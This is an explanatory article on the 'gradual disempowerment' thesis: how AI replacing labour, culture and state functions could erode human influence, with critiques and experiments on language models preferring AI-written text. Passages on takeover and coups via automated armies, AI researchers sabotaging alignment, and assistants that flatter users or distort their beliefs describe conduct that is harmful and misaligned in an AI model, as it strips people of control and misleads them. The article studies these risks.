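Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean things like beliefs, customs, art and ideologies. These spread from person to person and compete for attention, much as in natural selection. Variants that badly harm the people who adopt them tend to die out along with those people. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect in America, forbade sex even within marriage. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. This check is slow, and it fails when an idea spreads faster than it does damage, as war propaganda often has. Over centuries, though, it has favoured cultures in which people can live and raise children.

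Harm to people slows the spread of an idea only because ideas need people to spread them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise text for one another, so an idea could in principle spread among machines without being slowed by the harm it does to people. AI can also speed up the process of producing and selecting ideas. For example, a campaign can generate thousands of versions of a slogan and keep the most persuasive, long before anyone knows how believing it affects people.

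Cultural change is especially hard to resist because it affects what people want. In his 2026 essay, Kulveit compares people among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old among adults. The child has wishes, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. If they are religious, she will probably believe in God. He suggests that the law might have to protect adult minds from some kinds of interference, as it now protects children. He is unsure that this would work, and notes that economists who accept the idea could no longer start from classical liberal assumptions.

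Competition is not the only cause of such changes. Douglas wrote in *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* (2025) that some readers had read the paper mainly as a warning about competitive pressure, and he feared they would conclude that controlling competition would fully solve the problem. His counterexample was a technology that, like certain drugs, strengthens one of a person's drives at the expense of the others. It can make people destroy themselves even though it gives nobody a competitive advantage.

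### The state

A state needs taxes, soldiers and officials, and so far it has had to get them from its people. Even a dictator depends on this cooperation. When the Romanian army joined the protesters in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. A government with automated weapons would not face that risk, and one with automated offices would have no clerks who could leak a document or delay an order they thought was wrong. If it also taxed AI companies instead of workers, it would have little practical need for its citizens.

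The paper compares such a government with a rentier state, a country that lives on income from a natural resource such as oil. Its rulers can pay for the government without a productive population, and political scientists have long linked oil revenue to weaker democracy. The comparison may understate the danger, since even an oil state needs people to work as police officers and civil servants. But oil-funded autocracies differ from established democracies in many other ways, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to an established democracy. The Gulf monarchies also show that people can have very little say in government and still live well.

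Duvenaud gave a historical version of the argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his account, democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He imagined a country where 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest. They could block the roads every day, and he thought the state would have to restrict their freedom or collapse. The state would also lose less by restricting their freedom than governments would now, because governments now need people to move about freely to get to work.

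This could happen even if politicians aren't corrupt. Duvenaud expects them to rely on AI advisers because the advice will be good, and he thinks voters may feel better represented for a while. Later, a minister may find that nobody in the department understands the systems that run its services well enough to change them. Voters could elect a party that promised to stop AI from taking their jobs, but it would face the same foreign competition as the party it replaced. Duvenaud called himself an amateur in these matters and said he hoped to provoke historians, economists and sociologists into writing a better analysis.

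### Why one system may not correct another

When one part of society fails people, they usually turn to another. If employers pay badly, workers vote for a minimum wage. If a government ignores the public, newspapers and companies can put pressure on it. So if the economy no longer needs workers, the obvious response is for the state to tax the AI companies and share out the money.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution could replace the lost wages but leave people dependent on the state for their income. It would then matter far more that the state continued to serve their interests, and they would have fewer ways to make sure it did. People living on state payments could not strike, move to a country that wants their skills, or live on their wages while they protest, as workers can. The state would get its revenue from AI companies, so it would have strong reason to listen to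 them.

The payments could also turn citizens against one another. Duvenaud compared people who live on a fixed pot of money to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the rest. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and each group would have reason to argue that others deserved less. He conceded that people might instead campaign together for a larger pot.

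The economy, culture and the state also influence one another directly. Rich companies can pay for lobbying and media, and a public that admires AI may vote for fewer limits on it. More importantly, all three could weaken at about the same time and for the same reason, because each has served people partly because it depended on them. An ordinary recession leaves voters and the press as strong as before. If AI replaced workers, soldiers, officials and writers within a few decades, people would have much less to fall back on.

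### Richer but less influential

People could stay well off, with rising incomes, while their share of influence shrinks. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. The invented figures below illustrate how it could happen.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
| Wages | 60 | 100 |
| All other income | 40 | 900 |

Wages rise by two thirds, so if the population and prices stay the same, the average worker is richer than before. But wage earners used to have one and a half times as much income as everyone else, and now the others have nine times as much as they do. Suppose that both groups spend 1% of their income on trying to influence the government. Wage earners' spending rises from 0.6 to 1.0, while the others' spending rises from 0.4 to 9.0.

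Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derived a similar result from an economic model. He assumed that computers can do any work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Wages in the model can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, because nobody would pay a person more than that. Average wages still end up higher than they were before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy.

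Labour's share of income can then be at most H/(Q + H), where Q is the economy's total computing power and H is the amount needed to replace all human workers. H stays roughly constant while Q grows. When Q is nine times H, the share is at most 10%, as in the table, and when Q is 99 times H, it is at most 1%. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for the computing power civilisation might eventually have. Ten billion brains would come to 10²⁸, so labour's share would be at most about 10⁻²⁶.

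How much influence people lose depends on who receives the other 900. If ordinary people own the AI companies, directly or through pension funds, they can earn little from work and still have plenty of money. When Wiblin raised this point, Duvenaud drew a comparison with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing, but they mostly failed to share in the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. People might likewise own a machine economy on paper without understanding it or deciding anything in it. The comparison is a fair warning, but the aristocrats lost out to new owners, and a broad public that held shares in the new industries would start from a better position.

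### From less influence to poverty

In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs such as food and shelter. The changes in the table would not cause this on their own, because wages rise. For it to happen, wages would later have to fall or necessities would have to become much more expensive. People would also have to lose their other means of support, which are their property and payments from the state.

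*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how wages could fall. In its model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. At first automation raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive and people are still scarce. Past a certain point it lowers them, because people crowd into the tasks that remain. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. In a simulation where this takes twenty years, wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as it would with business as usual. If there is no maximum and enough difficult tasks remain, wages can rise forever. Kulveit and his co-authors based one of their graphs on this model.

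This result differs less from Restrepo's than it seems to, because in both models the cost of replacing a worker with a machine eventually limits the wage. Workers in Restrepo's model do well because replacing them still takes a lot of valuable computing power.

Kulveit's 2026 essay argues that replacements for human workers are likely to be cheap because an AI's owner can start another copy, so a person has to compete with the cost of running that copy. Economists often say that people will keep their jobs through comparative advantage, because even if AI is better at everything, it should specialise in what it does best and leave the rest to people. This assumes that an AI doing one job can't do another at the same time, but a copy can do the other job. If future AI replaces most labour as cheaply as today's systems replace dull copywriting, Kulveit thinks the theory is compatible with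 wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage, or less than a tenth of a cent an hour based on the US federal minimum of $7.25. At that wage nobody would bother to hire a person, who would be slow and need instructions in words.

Rising prices could have the same effect as falling wages. Suppose the workers in the table originally spend 30 of their 60 on food, housing and energy. When their wages reach 100, they can easily afford these necessities. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost 120, the workers can no longer afford them, even though their wages are higher than before AI. Korinek and Suh found that resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, can also hold back growth and worsen the fall in wages.

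Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period before this happens. Services would become cheap and excellent, and people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy kept doubling in size. The frightening phase would come when land or energy became scarce again. He imagines a family living on an acre of land, at peace with having left the economy. Others might see the family as criminally decadent, because the same acre and sunlight could support millions of digital minds that seemed more deserving.

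The family would still own the acre, but whether that protects them depends on the state. Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database, which a government enforces if it has the power and the will. Many regimes have taken people's property when it suited them. But keeping people alive would cost a huge economy very little, and Duvenaud admitted he had no decisive argument against the idea that people could collect a small rent forever.

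Absolute disempowerment is therefore much less certain than relative disempowerment, which could occur if AI replaced most labour and ownership remained narrow. But relative disempowerment would make absolute disempowerment harder to prevent, because people with little influence have few ways to defend their property or their state payments. Duvenaud put the chance that the world will have lost almost everything he values by 2100 at 70% to 80%. His estimate includes other risks besides gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some influence gradually and then lose control of a badly aligned AI, or face a faster takeover.

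### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure the problem, limit the influence of AI, strengthen the influence of people, and find out how to align whole societies.

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. In politics, researchers could track the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law, and the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. For culture, they could estimate how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. These figures would show where AI is replacing people, but they wouldn't directly show whether institutions still respond to people, since a parliament could use AI to draft every law and still follow its voters' wishes.

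Duvenaud said in 2025 that Turan, who runs Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He warned that it is hard to define what a group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else. In July 2026, Metaculus listed an AI Diffusion Index of 21 questions about how fast society adopts AI, but no index called the Gradual Disempowerment Index.

To limit AI's influence, governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work. Social disapproval of AI that acts without supervision could also help. Korinek and Suh's model gives some support to such limits. In the model, slower automation can bring workers significant gains, though with a growing loss of output, and wages can keep rising if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of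 priests and judges. The lost output is also the main weakness of the approach, because a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind others, so the limits probably need international agreement. Douglas thinks red tape is basically doomed in the long run but crucial in the short run.

Other proposals would give people new means of influence, including faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that would represent a person's interests at machine speed. A tenant's delegate, for instance, could negotiate with the landlord's AI or respond to every planning proposal in the district. Delegates may be the most practical idea for a competitive world, because people wouldn't have to give up the advantages of AI. But someone has to make sure that a delegate follows its user's wishes and doesn't reshape them,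 a difficulty ACS had already described for a single assistant.

The last remedy, which the paper calls ecosystem alignment, is research into how human values can survive in a large system of people, institutions and AIs. This research again needs the missing theory of wholes and parts. Douglas explained that giving individuals more power would not be enough, because citizens shape a society while the society shapes what they want. He wants a "friendly Leviathan", a state or civilisation that is neither too strong nor absent. His best guess is that people will have to wait for early aligned AGIs to work out the theory, though he thought it worth trying sooner.

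Douglas also wanted a clearer picture of a good outcome. He was spending most of his time looking for futures that are coherent, feasible and positive, and thought people should at least consider that the best one might be a future without AGI. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

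## Objections to gradual disempowerment and what the evidence says

Most critics of gradual disempowerment accept that AI could replace much human work. They disagree with Kulveit and his co-authors about how people would react, who would end up with power, and whether a faster disaster would come first.

### Where is the backlash?

One of the most detailed critiques also comes from Prague. In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario meets too little resistance. In it, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, a process called positive feedback. Real societies also have negative feedback, which pushes back harder the further things move in one direction. Jedlička finds only positive feedback in the Prague account and in Kasirzadeh's. He calls both technologically deterministic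 because technology drives events in them while people mostly look on.

Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. If the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, a backlash may follow even if bad management was the real cause. People who organise around such beliefs can form political blocs. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it. Both groups could also gain support for psychological reasons. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI restricts their freedom and try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

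Institutions also shape how a technology develops. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between rival railway gauges by law, and later builders had to follow that choice. Early decisions about AI, such as whether developers publish their models, could be just as hard to undo. Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss of influence would be global. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, so the same technology may have different effects in each place.

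These mechanisms lead to his main idea, the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI abruptly transforms the world. A social singularity is a break in society that people cause because they expect that point to arrive, and it happens when their reaction becomes strong enough to redirect how AI is developed or used. It could therefore come before the technological singularity, and could even prevent it.

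Jedlička is right that the paper says little about conflict. It considers revolt only briefly and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. His examples are weaker evidence that a revolt would succeed. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but neither group stopped mechanisation. He concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power for decades, and that the world could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

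Defenders of the paper could reply that protest works best while people are still needed. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, when the studios could not make their shows without them, and won rules on the use of AI. If AI had already written scripts as well as they did, the studios could have held out much longer. On this view, negative feedback weakens as AI improves, so a backlash would have to come early, when fewer people see the need for it.

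The defenders could add that their paper is a warning about what happens by default. A backlash that keeps people in control would show that Jedlička was right about society, but the warning would still have served its purpose if it helped to provoke that backlash.

### Would honest advisers be enough?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, raised a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if developers made AI that was truthful and served its users, anyone could ask a superhumanly capable adviser where events were heading. If it answered that they were about to lose all their influence, they would ask what to do about it.

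Davidson found it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power in such a world. There are only a few dozen of them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who breaks an agreement. AI could also help them negotiate. He guessed that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

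He also disputed that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argued that people are often selfish and incompetent, and compared letting them make important decisions to letting a ten-year-old do so. If an AI adviser gets a minister closer to what she wants, she arguably has more control than before.

Kulveit answered that a lot depends on what "aligned" means. If it means an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment can still happen. If it means the AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees with Davidson. He also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, politicians would rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why politicians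 wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good advice from AI is the "biggest reason for hope", but he had two doubts. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as he thinks they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have fully loyal AI. Almost everyone wants AI to refuse to help terrorists, but a government could extend the restriction to people who want to organise an effective protest. The public would then have a more limited AI than officials, whose AI would do whatever they asked.

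One proposal would make such control harder. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, suggested legally requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models. Those companies could then adapt the models to the interests of different users, without the security risks of publishing them. No single developer could decide how loyal everybody's assistant was. A government could still restrict all the companies at once, though, so the proposal addresses only part of Duvenaud's worry.

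Another co-author, apparently Krueger, argued that people may knowingly accept a bad deal. A ruler could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Rivals who refused similar deals would fall behind, so even those who cared about the distant future would feel pressure to accept. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might still fail to agree on how to split the gains.

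Davidson's own post had already set out the best case for gradual disempowerment he could make. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose systems don't seek power but aren't fully loyal either. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down bad news, so the companies invest less and less in honest ones. A minority keeps using truthful AI, but everyone else takes its warnings as an attack. In the end most resources go to things that no human values. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Companies need AI to be truthful wherever they can check its answers, and he thinks that truthfulness might carry over to other questions. He also expects half-loyal AI to be temporary, because millions of AI researchers working a hundred times faster than people would probably either finish solving alignment or turn out to be sabotaging it.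 Sabotage would be an ordinary AI takeover.

Davidson's objection holds if everyone has a wise and loyal AI adviser and listens to it. But an AI can obey its user without being that kind of adviser. As the ACS work on conflicting wishes showed, one part of a person may want the truth while another wants reassurance, and an assistant that reassures them is also doing what they want.

### Owners, voters and kings

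Davidson also thinks people can keep control through what they own. If AI does all the work and people own the AI, what used to be wages becomes income from capital, which still goes to people. If AIs did earn wages, their makers could keep adding copies until competition pushed the wages down to the cost of running them, so the AIs would have nothing to save. Governments could tax any remaining AI income at more than 50%.

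Davidson suggested that a government could keep people from depending on it every year by giving everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. At a 5% annual return, each person would need $600,000 to live on $30,000 a year. No country could afford that now, but the plan assumes that AI has made the economy many times larger.

Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, and he doubted that money collected in someone's name stays under that person's control. His example was Britain's tax office, which is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and which he traced to the customs collectors of the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a lot of say over those taxes and could spend the money, but now has very little of either power.

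One commenter thought this example supported the other side, because English and French kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. The modern equivalent would be a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender elsewhere. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's point that legal ownership can outlast real control.

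Duvenaud replied that pensioners face more risk than workers, because workers who lose their savings can earn more, while pensioners who lose their pension may starve. He also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. This was an unplanned result of consumer protection laws and rules that discourage companies from selling shares to the public. Another commenter seems right to answer that AIs would face the same barriers, so the example shows some people getting richer than others, not AIs getting richer than people.

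Even very rich people might not keep control of their own opinions. Davidson expected people with money to shape culture through what they choose to watch and read. Kulveit thought that this treats tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He believed, for example, that anonymous Twitter accounts run by people with almost no money had influenced Elon Musk's views. The commenter who wrote about the kings was more hopeful. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no royalist writer was as witty. With advanced AI, a group with 1% of the budget might produce material as engaging as a group with 99%, so people could choose the side they found more appealing.

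Davidson accepts that ownership would protect only some people. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated, and he agrees that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. He mostly disagrees with the paper about whether the last few hundred powerful people would lose control too. A cleaner with no shares loses influence in either case. Wider ownership and stronger courts would help her if billionaires gain the power she loses, but they may not be enough if nobody gains it.

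### Would a sudden disaster come first?

Davidson would work on faster dangers first, and thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup becomes visible, it may be too late to stop, and someone powerful will resist every attempt. A gradual loss of influence leaves time to study the problem and respond, with help from better AI.

The time available for institutions to drift depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. A 2026 debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*, was about whether human-level AI could lead within a year or so to tens of billions of superintelligences, each far more competent than human experts in every field. That would leave hardly any time for drift. The host had long been sceptical, because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow progress. The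 share of research that AI does inside the leading laboratories is relevant but can't settle the question, because AI could do nearly all the programming and analysis while a shortage of chips still delayed experiments.

Duvenaud also expects a faster loss of control to finish the process, but he thinks gradual disempowerment would make that faster loss easier. Coup plotters today have to convince many soldiers, who can call one another to find out who is in charge. If a few administrators controlled an automated army, whoever gained their access could take over without convincing anyone. A sudden takeover may therefore be the more likely ending, with gradual disempowerment as one of its causes.

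*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Leading AI companies typically test for capabilities related to sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because these tests examine a model, they can't show whether a ministry still employs anyone who could do the work without it. Even if everyone followed Davidson's advice to wait, someone would have to monitor institutions to know when to stop waiting.

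### Does keeping people involved cost too much?

The paper's argument needs competition to punish organisations that leave people in charge. How much that matters depends on the size of the penalty and on whether it compounds. Suppose two equally large firms compete. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 20% a year. The other keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows more slowly. These invented figures show the second firm's share of their combined size:

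| Yearly growth with people in charge | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 42% | 30% |
| 10% | 15% | 1% |

After half a century, the firm with human managers is still a serious competitor under the small penalty but hardly matters under the large one. A single delay of a few months would do much less damage than either penalty, because the firm would fall behind only once. Davidson thinks the pressure to compete is weaker than the paper assumes, since governments can regulate companies and only a few states lead in AI. Duvenaud expects this pressure to become very strong. He thinks people will one day consider it irresponsible for a hospital to let a human operate, as they would if it let a child do the surgery.

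Statistics on business adoption don't measure this penalty, because a law firm counts as an adopter whether every partner uses a chatbot or AI has replaced its junior lawyers. Productivity figures have a similar weakness, because output per worker can rise whether AI helps people or replaces them. Low figures would show that the process had not gone far yet, which is consistent with the paper. A better test would compare similar organisations that differ in how many decisions they leave to people, and follow them for years.

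Consumer products provide some evidence that competition pushes companies towards disempowering users. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. If companies train their chatbots on such ratings, or compete for them, they have an incentive to increase it. However, ratings reflect how people feel at the time, and some of these users may have regretted the conversation later.

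*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the same pressure could work in government. The process starts with AI systems that direct resources to whatever attracts the most attention. Careful human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more of it. People lose the skills they no longer use and eventually can't challenge the decisions. Each step is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure any of them. The later steps also wouldn't happen if officials kept practising those skills, as airline pilots do in simulators.

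### Would people notice in time?

Davidson's case for waiting assumes that people will see the problem as it develops. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, warns that control over military AI could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. It also argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Until researchers have one, they can't say which changes should be treated as warning signs.

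A single user can have the same difficulty. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops questioning its answers, and the answers themselves help cause this. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 answers are harmful, and that users catch every harmful answer they check. A new user who checks 90% of the answers will miss one harmful answer on average. After a year of good experiences, the user checks only 10% and misses nine. The AI hasn't become worse, so a safety test before release would not have revealed the change.

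*Who's in Charge?* is the most direct attempt so far to measure disempowerment in real use. Besides the three kinds of distortion, it looks for factors that can worsen them, including emotional attachment, reliance, and treating the AI as an authority. It doesn't count deference as a problem in itself. A cook who follows a chatbot's recipe is not disempowered, but a man who sends his wife a chatbot's message that doesn't express what he values might be.

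The researchers found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The rate was higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over the period of the study. At a rate just below one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have almost 100,000 of these daily. But the study covers only one company's chatbot, and it measures the potential for harm because researchers usually can't see what a user did afterwards. It also covers only effects on individuals. A government could ignore its citizens even if they all thought clearly, so a low rate is no evidence that institutions still respond to people.

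AI companions could weaken resistance by making people attached to the systems that replace them. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which young children quickly bonded with robots that offered touch and warmth but could not speak. Within days, the robots comforted the children when the children were separated from their mothers. Jedlička says there is no conclusive evidence yet that robots replace parents in the long run. Figures on how many people use AI companions also don't show whether the users see less of their friends or would vote differently.

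Jedlička's examples of resistance include the writers' strike, hunger strikes against advanced AI, and attempts to sabotage models by feeding them bad data. He thinks that workers now at risk may organise better than the Luddites did, because many are highly skilled professionals. But he concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. They are evidence that negative feedback exists, but it is unclear whether it will be strong enough.

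Forecasts might provide an earlier warning. Duvenaud and a few others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, have been training language models only on texts from before a certain year, such as 1930. They can then test how well a model predicts the headlines of 1940. If a method works on the past, they can use it with a current model to predict the effects of a particular policy. Duvenaud hopes that politicians would agree more easily on costly measures if a neutral system had predicted the consequences. The main practical problem is that later knowledge keeps getting into the old texts. The method may also work less well if the world starts changing faster.

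### Could people take their influence back?

Kulveit and his co-authors describe a permanent catastrophe, so losing influence for a decade would be bad but would not qualify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly that surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The paper represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but notes that this number does not show how influence is distributed. A middling score could describe a society in which everyone has some say, or one in which a small group decides almost everything.

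No current statistic can show that a loss is permanent. Researchers could look at whether people keep the means to reverse it: staff who can run a service without AI, courts that can overrule an automated decision, and contracts that let a government change supplier. A city that automated its benefits office could undo the mistake in a few years if it had kept these, but might need decades if it had dismissed the staff and lost the records of how they worked, even if every voter supported the reversal.

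Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on whether coordination improves before people lose too much influence. People now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. He expects AI to make coordination easier, perhaps by enforcing treaties that all sides can inspect, while human influence declines. People can write protections for themselves into agreements made early enough, but machines may make later agreements with one another. He compares people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single city government could decide to protect the forest, but without one, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of it.

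## Experiments on how AI systems behave toward people and each other

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. ACS studies whole systems largely because AI systems that behave well in such tests may still form companies and markets that don't serve people. Researchers have tested small versions of this problem by checking whether AI treats people fairly when it chooses between human and machine work, and whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, still behave well in groups.

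### Choosing between human and AI writing

*AI–AI bias*, by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, tested whether language models prefer a product, paper or film when a language model has written the description. The journal PNAS published the study in summer 2025. Three of the six authors, Gavenčiak, Böhm and Kulveit, belong to ACS.

Laurito and colleagues took their design from research on hiring. In a well-known Swedish study, researchers sent employers matching job applications, some with a Swedish-sounding name and some with an Arab-sounding one, so any difference in the replies had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues kept the item the same and varied its description. They never told the models who had written each description, so the only clue to the author was the writing.

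The researchers collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models then wrote their own versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of facts, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, the models received the full text without its abstract. They also got a word limit, because otherwise they wrote two to three times as much as the scientists. For the films, they got only the title and year.

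Each model then had to recommend a product to a client, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, choosing between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a human and the other by an AI. Every pair appeared twice, the second time in reverse order, because language models often pick whichever option comes first.

Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose between the descriptions, because the AI text might simply have been better. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, compared the human descriptions with those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The researchers counted as bias only the amount by which models chose AI text more often than people did.

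| Item | AI writer | People chose AI text | Models chose AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described.

Even when each pair is shown in both orders, a model's habit of picking the first item can hide some of its preference for AI text. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. AI text comes first in half of the comparisons, so out of 100 choices it gets 40 from the habit and 18 from the other 20 choices. The measured preference is therefore 58% rather than 90%. Some of the real models had a fairly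 strong habit of picking the first item. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. The true preference for AI text may therefore be stronger than the figures in the table, at least for those models.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier version of the experiment in the preprint *AI AI Bias*. This version did not include films, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote texts, though other models also made choices. People picked GPT-4's product descriptions 28% of the time, compared with 36% in the version later published in PNAS. GPT-4 picked whichever product came first about 75% of the time, compared with 57% in the PNAS version. In the preprint, the researchers called the result for papers inconclusive because people liked GPT-4's abstracts too. In the PNAS version, they treat the remaining gap between models and people as evidence of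 bias.

The preprint's raw counts show a small problem with the percentages for people. People could answer that they had no preference, which the percentages count as a choice against the AI text, while the models had to choose. Without these answers, people's preference for GPT-4's abstracts rises from 60% to 65%. If the PNAS figures use the same method, some of the smaller gaps between people and models are slightly too wide, but the gap for products would hardly change.

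### Is AI text simply better?

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, pointed out that the models were never told who had written a text, so the effect may not come from recognising AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that the comparison with people was meant to address the possibility that AI text simply communicates well. They accepted that the models might be reacting to style, in a kind of halo effect, but thought this would harm people just as much. They wanted to study the risk that AI text is "better" only in the sense that it works better on other AIs.

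The reply works well for products. Professionals often wrote the shop's descriptions, and people preferred these by a wide margin, while the models preferred the AI versions by an even wider one. The reply works less well for papers and films, because people also tended to prefer GPT-4's text there and the study relies on six raters for each. Films have the further problem that the model was given only the title and year and had to recall the plot, so its summary could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

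The experiment also didn't test whether the bias would harm buyers, for example by leading a model to recommend a worse or more expensive product because its description sounded like AI. Both descriptions were of the same product, so the buyer got the same thing either way and only the human seller lost out.

The models don't seem to favour their own text over other models' text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the public data, matched every published figure, and compared how often models chose each kind of text over the human version. For products, they chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was about two percentage points. Of the 120 ways to relabel which model counts as a text's own author, 17 gave a difference at least as large, so it could easily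 be chance. Żatuchin declares an interest, running a company that measures how AI describes brands, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

Laurito and colleagues worry about two possible futures. In the first, companies use AI to sort through applications and offers, and people who can't or won't pay for a good writing assistant lose out. They call this a "gate tax". The models' shared preferences make the tax easier to pay, because text from one model also does well with the others. But the models favored GPT-4's product descriptions considerably more than GPT-3.5's, so people with access to the best model may still have an advantage. In the second, more speculative future, AI agents do business on their own and gradually come to deal mostly with one another. People could then lose customers even where they were as good and as cheap as the machines, which would add to the economic pressure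 behind gradual disempowerment.

### Do newer models have the same bias?

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so they are very old by the standards of late 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, though related tests exist.

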